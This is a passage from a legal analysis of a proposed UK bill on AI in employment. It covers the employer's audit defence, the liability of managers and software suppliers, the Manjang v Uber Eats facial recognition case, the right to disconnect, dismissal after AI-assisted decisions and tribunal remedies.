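The audit defence could leave a claimant worse off than she is under existing law. Suppose she had figures showing that the system put women on inferior projects twice as often as men. At present, those figures might shift the burden of proof to the employer, which would lose if it could neither explain nor justify them. Under the bill, the employer could admit that it had no explanation and still win because of its audit. One solution would be to deny the employer this defence where the claimant could prove her case under the ordinary two-stage rule, without relying on subsection (3A).

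In the second example, software that monitors staff messages for suspicious conduct flags a conversation between a Black employee and a white employee, without indicating that either is more to blame. Their manager disciplines only the Black employee, without investigating, and falsely gives a worse behavioural record as the reason. The employee does not know how the manager decided, and blames the software.

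The employer can prove that the software did not discriminate, but cannot prove the same of the manager. It still escapes liability because it had taken steps to prevent managers from discriminating once the software flags possible misconduct. According to the notes, the manager can be personally liable because the decision was his alone. It seems odd that a software audit should help an employer defend a claim about a manager's racism, but the outcome would not be entirely new, since the Equality Act already protects employers that took all reasonable steps to prevent an employee from discriminating.

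The manager might also avoid liability by arguing that he cannot be liable if his employer is not. Section 110 generally makes an employee liable only if the employer has also broken the Act. An employee can still be liable if the employer wins on the reasonable-steps defence, but the bill adds no such exception for the audit defence.

In the third example, a manager dismisses a junior employee after considering five factors, one of which is the output of an AI tool. The employee alleges that both the tool's output and the manager's decision were discriminatory. The employer cannot show that the tool or the manager's use of the other four factors was fair, because both the tool and the manager's reasoning are opaque. The employer had audited the tool and required managers to record their reasons, but nobody checked whether those reasons were clear and non-discriminatory, so the defence fails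 and the employer is liable.

### Managers and suppliers

The manager in the third example would not be personally liable. Clause 27 protects an employee who "relied to any extent" on AI-assisted decision-making deployed by the employer. Allen and Masters justify this by saying that the employer is best placed to reduce the risk of discrimination. The protection is fair to a junior recruiter whose employer tells her to follow the software's ranking, but much less fair if a manager bases a dismissal mainly on his own prejudice and uses the software for a fifth of his reasons.

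Clause 27 matters most when the employer also has a defence. If someone in the third example had checked the managers' written reasons, the employer might have won, and clause 27 would still have protected the manager. The dismissed employee could then have recovered nothing from either of them, even if the manager had dismissed him because of his race. Clause 27 should cover only discrimination that the system introduced and that the employee relying on the clause had no good reason to suspect.

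A claimant might try to sue the software supplier instead. Under subsection (3C), an employer's successful defence does not prevent others in the value chain from being liable under parts of the Equality Act other than Part 5, which covers work. But the subsection only preserves existing liability. The woman on the inferior projects was neither the supplier's employee nor its customer, so it is unclear what claim she would have. If she had one outside Part 5, she would probably have to bring it in an ordinary civil court, where she might have to pay the supplier's costs if she lost.

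Suppliers that act as an employer's agent are more exposed. Clause 26 treats an agent's authorised AI-assisted decisions as those of both the agent and the employer. The notes give the example of a recruitment website based in Germany whose AI tool tends to show better-paid British vacancies to white men. A Black man who missed an advertisement could sue the website as the employer's agent. Clause 30 would remove an old rule that could have protected the website because it was based in an EU country. If the website had built the tool itself, it could not use the audit defence.

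American applicants are trying a similar argument in *Mobley v Workday*, a case about recruitment software. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court has allowed them to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its tools. They can sue over what Workday's own AI does, but not over screening by criteria that an employer chose. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. It refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers. A British claimant who could sue only the supplier might have the same difficulty getting evidence.

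### Jobseekers and unseen advertisements

The Equality Act already protects people who apply for jobs. Clause 25 would extend this protection to the way employers identify jobseekers and advertise to them. In the notes' example, a healthcare provider asks a recruitment agent to find 50 nurses. The agent targets the advertisements with an AI tool, which does not show them to a man looking for nursing work because it predicts that only women will be interested. He could sue the provider or the agent.

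The case resembles an example in the notes where an AI tool also chose the audience for a job advertisement and an explanation was not reasonably practicable. If both examples concerned the same man, he would have no right to an explanation but could still bring a discrimination claim, and the employer would have to prove that his sex was not the reason.

This is consistent with the principle that the employer should bear the risk of not knowing, but applies it severely. The provider could ask the platform what proportion of the advertisement's viewers were men, but even a balanced audience would not show why the tool had left the claimant out. The provider also could not easily audit each stage in the development of a social media company's advertising system. Every other man on the platform who wanted nursing work and never saw the advertisement could make the same allegation, though he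 would have to learn that the advertisement existed, which may keep the number of claims down.

### *Manjang v Uber Eats*

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier of African descent, began working for Uber Eats in November 2019. Couriers had to photograph themselves to use the app, and could choose whether software or a person compared the picture with their profile. On 30 April 2021 the company told him it was suspending him permanently for sharing his account. Later that evening it told him he had failed a facial recognition check. He replied that the algorithm appeared to be racist and asked for a human to review the photographs.

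He brought claims of indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (punishing someone for complaining about discrimination). He received a different explanation only after this, and the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) sets it out. Uber said that he had chosen the software for 36 of his 43 checks and passed every time. Human reviewers had wrongly failed one photograph in December 2020, and in April 2021 Uber's systems had detected login attempts that suggested more than one person was using the account. Uber had restored his access in September without telling him.

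Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claims because they rested on a factual mistake. The judge refused, finding that full disclosure of documents was needed to establish what had happened. She largely confirmed that decision 14 months later, after appeals, further amendments and a hearing with an 847-page bundle of documents, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023). A 17-day final hearing was due in November 2024, but the parties settled in March that year. The EHRC, which had helped to fund the case, announced the payout in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Uber did not admit liability, and the law firm BCLP notes in *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) that, because of the settlement, the claim that the software was racially biased was never tested.

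The case is a good test of subsection (3A) because the two sides disagreed about whether AI had caused the suspension. If a claimant had to prove that AI was the cause, Mr Manjang would have faced much the same dispute under the bill. If an allegation or reasonable grounds were enough, Uber's own message about facial recognition would have sufficed. Uber would then have had to show that neither the software nor its human reviewers had discriminated, or that it could justify any disadvantage to Black couriers. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes the checks as a safety feature that Uber introduced to meet licensing requirements, and that purpose might have formed part of a justification.

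The facial recognition software came from Microsoft, so Uber might have tried the audit defence, but it would have had to explain why it sent Mr Manjang's complaint to the wrong team, which did not pass it to the independent reviewers. The bill would not have settled the question of his employment status, and he would still have had to show that the Equality Act's employment provisions covered him.

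Bates Wells, the law firm that represented him, called the current protections "inadequate". They appear to have changed little since. Parliament does not appear to have amended section 136 to deal with AI, and no British tribunal appears to have ruled on whether a workplace AI system discriminated. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and called for immediate government action. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16* advertised an event in autumn 2026 about the EHRC's message on AI and proxy data, meaning information that can stand in for a characteristic such as sex. But the EHRC does not appear to have published detailed guidance on how an employer should audit an AI system for discrimination. Clause 42 would require it to write that guidance, and until it did, employers would have little idea what kind of audit would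 protect them.

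## The right to disconnect, dismissal and tribunal remedies

Clauses 31 and 32 of the bill would let employees ignore work outside their working hours. Clauses 33 to 36 would protect them from dismissal based on unfair use of an AI-assisted decision. Employees would enforce both rights, like the bill's other rights, in employment tribunals. However, the amount they could recover would depend heavily on which right the employer had violated.

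### The right to disconnect

Clause 31 would add a section 63L to the Employment Rights Act 1996. An employer could not require an employee to monitor or answer work-related communications, or do any other work, outside normal working hours. A different arrangement could be set by a collective agreement with a trade union or by a workforce agreement, which elected representatives usually sign where there is no union. The employer could also rely on "a genuine economic or functional emergency", but would have to prove it. Employers would have to send every employee an annual statement of the right, and Acas, the public conciliation service, would have to publish a code of practice.

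The clause restricts what an employer may require outside normal hours, so a manager may still email at 9 pm if she is happy to wait until morning for a reply. If she asks someone who starts at 9 am for figures by 8 am, she has required work outside normal hours, even if she never says so. Clause 32 also bars an employer from subjecting someone to a detriment for failing to respond. This would cover a manager who demands nothing but passes over people for promotion because they don't reply at night.

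The right to disconnect does not depend on the use of AI. A phone call from a human supervisor counts as much as an automated alert. CMS calls the right's place in the bill "perhaps slightly incongruous". Allen and Masters took the text from amendments that the think tank Autonomy had proposed. In their notes, they justify the right by citing the importance of rest and developments abroad, and do not mention AI. The union Prospect, which contributed to the drafting, had long campaigned for the right, according to its *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI* (2024).

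The best argument for including a right to disconnect in the bill is that AI can intensify work. One employer in the notes uses an online tool that allocates tasks, sets deadlines and records when people were "last active". Such a tool can assign a task at 11 pm, when no manager is working, and employees may do it that night to avoid a low activity score. But a right limited to AI-assigned tasks would be hard to use, because employees often cannot tell whether a person or a program set the deadline.

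The bill is carelessly drafted on working hours. Section 63L defines "agreed working hours" as the time for which the employer has agreed to pay, and presumes that these are the hours in the employee's written terms. But the prohibition refers to "normal working hours", which the bill does not define. Suppose a shop assistant's 20-hour contract also obliges her to work paid overtime in December. The employer has agreed to pay for the extra hours, but few people would call them normal. If the prohibition applies outside normal hours, the employer could not insist on the overtime without a collective or workforce agreement. The 1996 Act defines normal working hours for people entitled to overtime pay, but as a number of hours, which does not help to decide whether a call at 7 pm falls outside them. Using "agreed" throughout the bill would solve most of the problem.

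The notes add to the confusion by mentioning an individual opt-out that the clause does not contain. In their example, an employee who works from 9 to 5 need not check her emails after 5 unless an exemption applies or she has "signed an opt out". Leaving this out of the clause is sensible, because an employer could put an opt-out in every new contract.

Clause 32 also omits the exceptions in clause 31. If a hospital's computers failed on a Saturday, the hospital could require a technician to help, but on a literal reading it could not give her a written warning for refusing. Clause 34 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for such a refusal, but only "in so far as section 63L applies", and clause 32 needs the same words.

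### Other countries and the British "right to switch off"

The notes cite Ireland as having taken similar steps, but the Irish rules are weaker. A code of practice took effect there in April 2021, according to the British Safety Council's *UK government explores options on giving workers the right to switch off*. As Brightmine summarises it, employees have a right not to work routinely outside normal hours and a right not to be penalised for refusing, and everyone has a duty to respect other people's right to disconnect. Breaking the code is not an offence, but employees can use it as evidence before a court or the Workplace Relations Commission. The TUC's bill has no equivalent of the duty to respect other people's right to disconnect, so colleagues would remain free to message each other in the evening.

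Australian legislation lets employees refuse to monitor, read or answer contact from work outside their hours unless the refusal is unreasonable. The right began in August 2024 for larger businesses and a year later for small ones. Whether a refusal is reasonable depends on factors such as the reason for the contact, the disruption, any extra pay and the employee's role. A well-paid operations director might therefore have to take a call that a junior clerk could ignore. Clause 31 would treat them alike, which makes the rule easier to understand but means employers would rely more on the emergency exception.

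There is little evidence of what these rules have achieved. Bloomberg Law's *UK Tones Down Worker ‘Right to Switch Off’ Demands on Firms* (2024) describes the Irish rules as having had limited impact. The Irish Times' *‘Don’t join Zoom from the beach’* (2026) reports that, five years after the code began, workers were being reminded of their right to switch off on summer leave. The reminder is consistent with limited impact but does not measure it. Australia's right is newer, and it is too early to conclude that a statute works better than a code.

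In Britain, Labour promised a "right to switch off" before the 2024 election. By August 2024, ministers preferred a code of practice to legislation, according to Bloomberg Law. In December, the minister Justin Madders confirmed that the right was not in the Employment Rights Bill and promised a full public consultation on a statutory code (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Conditions of Employment*, 2024).

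In March 2025, a government source told the *Sunday Times* that the right to switch off was "dead". Lynch (2025), in *Labour's 'right to switch off' faces axe this week*, attributes the change to a wish to restore business confidence after a rise in employers' national insurance contributions. However, Madders was still referring to the planned code on 20 March (Parallel Parliament, *Conditions of Employment*, 2025).

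An amendment in the House of Lords would have stopped employers from requiring workers to handle work correspondence outside their working hours (UK Parliament). One speaker sympathised with the aim but objected that the Employment Rights Bill already created considerable uncertainty for employers about shifts and flexible working (Parallel Parliament). The UK government's *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), a timetable updated in April, does not list a right to disconnect. In July, an MP was still asking when ministers would consult on it (UK Parliament, 2026).

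The government has since turned to flexible working. In September 2026 it promised that employers would have to meet employees and explain why before refusing their requests for it, according to LADbible's *New working from home rules explained as Andy Burnham plans huge changes* (2026). That might help employees change their hours, but it would not stop employers from demanding work outside them.

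Even if the promised code appeared, it would do less than clause 31. Lancaster University's *Will a ‘right to switch off’ statutory Code of Practice be strong* points out that a code would not prohibit out-of-hours contact. Lewis Silkin's *New deal talking points* explains that, like the proposed code on workplace monitoring, it would mainly let tribunals adjust compensation by up to 25 per cent.

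### Dismissal after an AI-assisted decision

Clause 33 would make a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was "unfair reliance on high-risk decision-making". Employees would have this protection from their first day. The employer would have to show that the decision-making was fair, and the tribunal would have to examine how far the employer had complied with the bill's rules on risk assessments, consultation, registers, explanations, human reconsideration and emotion recognition.

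In the notes' example, an AI tool issues three warnings to an employee. He asks for a human to reconsider them, but nobody does, and at the disciplinary hearing he disputes that his conduct justified them. The employer dismisses him for repeated misconduct six months into the job. Allen and Masters conclude that the dismissal is automatically unfair.

The result seems right, but the wording does not clearly produce it. Tribunals normally treat the reason for a dismissal as the facts or beliefs that led the employer to dismiss. Here, that reason is misconduct. Unfair reliance on software is how the employer came to believe in the misconduct, and no employer would give that as its reason for dismissing someone. A tribunal would probably interpret the clause to cover such a dismissal anyway, since the clause would otherwise have almost no effect. The clause would be safer if it covered any dismissal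 in which the employer relied unfairly on a high-risk decision.

The bill does not define "unfair reliance" either. If the employee had asked for reconsideration only ten days before his dismissal, the employer would still have been within its 28 days and so would not have broken clause 18, but dismissing him without waiting for the outcome would look unfair. If a manager had watched the video footage behind each warning, heard the employee's account and upheld all three warnings, the employer should win. A date missing from the register of AI systems should not change that result, because the tribunal must examine compliance but need not treat every breach as decisive.

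Clause 36 would add interim relief, an order that can keep an employee's pay going until the final hearing. This is valuable to someone who cannot afford to wait, but the existing rules require an application within seven days of the dismissal and a claim that looks likely to succeed. An employee dismissed on 5 June would have to apply by 12 June. If he asked for an explanation of the AI tool's warnings on 5 June, the employer could take until 3 July to reply. Clause 36 does not extend interim relief to people dismissed for ignoring messages.

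The bill leaves gaps in its protection for people who assert their new rights. Dismissal would be automatically unfair if the employee had brought proceedings or alleged that the employer had infringed those rights. But someone who only asks for an explanation has not alleged an infringement, so this rule would not cover her. The bill also does not protect her from lesser retaliation, such as a cut in her shifts, although it does give that protection to people who ignore messages. Clause 32 could easily cover both groups.

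#### The Employment Rights Act 2025

When the TUC published the bill, an employee usually needed two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. From 1 January 2027 the period falls to six months and the cap on the compensatory award ends, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. The two-year rule still applies to dismissals that take effect before that date. Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) gives the current cap as the lower of 52 weeks' pay and £123,543. The government expects removing the cap to make little difference to most claimants, because the vast majority of awards are well below it.

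The employee in the notes' example could therefore bring an ordinary claim in 2027 if he had completed his six months. Clause 33 would still help employees with shorter service. It would also help him by requiring the employer to defend the fairness of the AI tool's warnings from the start. In an ordinary claim, tribunals are reluctant to reopen an earlier warning unless the employer issued it in bad faith or it was manifestly inappropriate.

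The bill's six-month time limit was twice the usual limit for tribunal claims in 2024. Six months is now the normal limit for most claims about events on or after 1 October 2026, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026). Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* confirms that this includes discrimination and unfair dismissal claims.

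### What a tribunal could order

The remedies differ more than the bill's common six-month limit suggests.

| Right | Who can claim | Burden of proof | When a tribunal may accept a late claim | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and human reconsideration | Employees, workers and jobseekers | Employer | If just and equitable | Declaration, compensation up to "£xx", recommendation |
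| Limit on emotion recognition | Employees, workers and jobseekers | Not stated | If just and equitable | Declaration, compensation up to "£xx", recommendation |
| Right to disconnect | Employees | Employer for an emergency, otherwise not stated | If claiming in time was not reasonably practicable | Declaration, and up to a day's pay for each day of breach |
| Protection from unfair reliance on a high-risk decision | Employees | Employer, on fairness | If claiming in time was not reasonably practicable | Usual unfair dismissal remedies, recommendation |

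Under clause 19, the time limit for a complaint starts the day after the employer's last chance to comply. The call-centre employee who asked for an explanation on 1 June was due a reply by 29 June. If none came, the failure would date from 30 June and she would have until 29 December to complain, or longer if Acas conciliation extended the deadline. When deciding whether to accept a late claim, the tribunal would have to consider how visible the employer's failure was and any attempt to resolve the matter without litigation.

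Clause 19 also requires the employer to prove that it complied. Clause 22, on emotion recognition, has no such rule, so the claimant would normally have to prove her case. This is the wrong way round, because an employee knows whether she received an explanation, but a cashier suspended for "suspicious behaviour" may have no idea that software analysed her face. She could check the employer's register of AI systems, which should list the system's purpose and the type of data it uses. If the system was not listed, she could complain about the register under clause 19, where the employer has the burden of proof. It would be simpler to repeat that burden in clause 22.

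The bill prints most of its compensation limits as "£xx" and leaves the Secretary of State to set them, so it is unclear how much an employer could have to pay for failing to explain a decision. Clause 20 expressly allows compensation for injury to feelings when an employer fails to explain or reconsider a decision, but Clause 23 does not mention it for emotion recognition, where hurt feelings may be the main harm.

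#### The limit for the right to disconnect

The disconnect right has an actual formula. The tribunal must order damages of no more than the employee's "pro rata daily wages" for each day of breach. Someone who earns £35,000 a year and works 260 days earns about £135 a day:

£35,000 ÷ 260 = £134.62

If her employer made her answer emails on twelve evenings, she could get at most about £1,615, whether the emails took two minutes or three hours each evening. The text does not rule out the tribunal dividing her salary by 365 days instead, which would lower the maximum to about £1,151.

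Few people would bring a claim against their current employer for that amount. But an employee who had to work on 230 evenings in a year could claim up to about £30,960 if she complained within six months of the last one and the tribunal treated them as a series. The clause also provides separately that the tribunal "may make an award of compensation", without a limit. It is unclear whether this is a second award or the same one described twice.

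#### Recommendations

A recommendation could be more useful than the compensation. Under clause 44, the tribunal would specify steps to put right the breach and prevent another, with a deadline of up to 52 weeks, and could ask for progress reports. According to the notes, it might recommend that an employer set up a review panel, retrain staff, publish its promotion criteria, or stop using a system whose main parameters it cannot explain. In discrimination cases, tribunals can currently recommend only steps that would reduce the effect on the claimant, which are of little use if she has already left. Recommendations under the bill could still help her former colleagues.

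If the employer culpably failed to comply in full with the recommendation, the tribunal would have to award the claimant further compensation. The maximum award is uncertain because two clauses contradict each other. Clause 44 sets it at "£xx", a placeholder. Clause 20 uses the maximum in section 157(5) of the Data Protection Act 2018, which for a company is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That limit applies to regulators' fines and would be remarkably high for one person's compensation. But a limit of a few thousand pounds would make it cheaper for a large employer to ignore the recommendation than to replace its software.

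### Whether individual claims would be enough

All these remedies depend on someone bringing a claim. Mr Manjang's final hearing was due about three and a half years after Uber Eats suspended him. His case was unusually complicated, but disputes about opaque software often will be complicated too. The government expects the shorter qualifying period for unfair dismissal to add about 3,000 claims a year to the tribunals' workload, according to Jones Day's *Key changes to employment laws under the new UK Employment Rights Act* (2026).

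A delay of even one year would affect some of the bill's rights more than others. Compensation for a lost job is still useful when it arrives late, but an explanation of why software rejected a job application is much less useful once someone else has held the job for a year. A jobseeker then has little reason to pursue an explanation unless she suspects discrimination. Recommendations have a similar weakness, because a claimant who has moved on may never learn whether the employer complied. A tribunal could reduce this problem by ordering progress reports and ensuring that someone reads them.

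Under clause 41 and Schedule 4 of the bill, regulators could demand an employer's AI risk assessments and register, and go to court if it refused. Withholding them without a reasonable excuse, or falsifying them, would be an offence, punishable by a fine of up to £5,000 in Scotland and an unlimited fine in England and Wales. However, the bill gives regulators no new power to bring a claim for the person affected. The Fair Work Agency, which the government established on 7 April 2026, is a possible model. According to Legal Choices' *Implementation timetable for the Employment Rights Act 2025*, the agency is expected to be able to bring tribunal proceedings in some cases. If it could do so when an employer failed to give an explanation, the right to an explanation would depend less on jobseekers who have nothing to gain from a hearing.

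Clause 46 would allow the Secretary of State to remove or modify several duties, including explanations and human reconsideration, for any employer with fewer than ten employees, which could leave some people with no right to enforce. The aim is to avoid overburdening very small firms, such as a dental practice with eight staff. But because the clause counts only employees, its literal wording would also cover a care app company with nine employees and 400 care workers who have no contract of employment. Counting everyone who works for the business would prevent this. The power does not extend to emotion recognition, discrimination, dismissal or the right to disconnect.

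Clause 50 would bring the whole Act into force two years after Parliament passed it, unless the Secretary of State brought parts into force sooner. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, a worker might have to wait until 1 March 2029 to ask for an explanation. Regulators need some of that time to write guidance, especially on audits, and employers need it to assess their systems. The right to disconnect needs much less preparation, so ministers could bring it into force early, once Acas had published its code.
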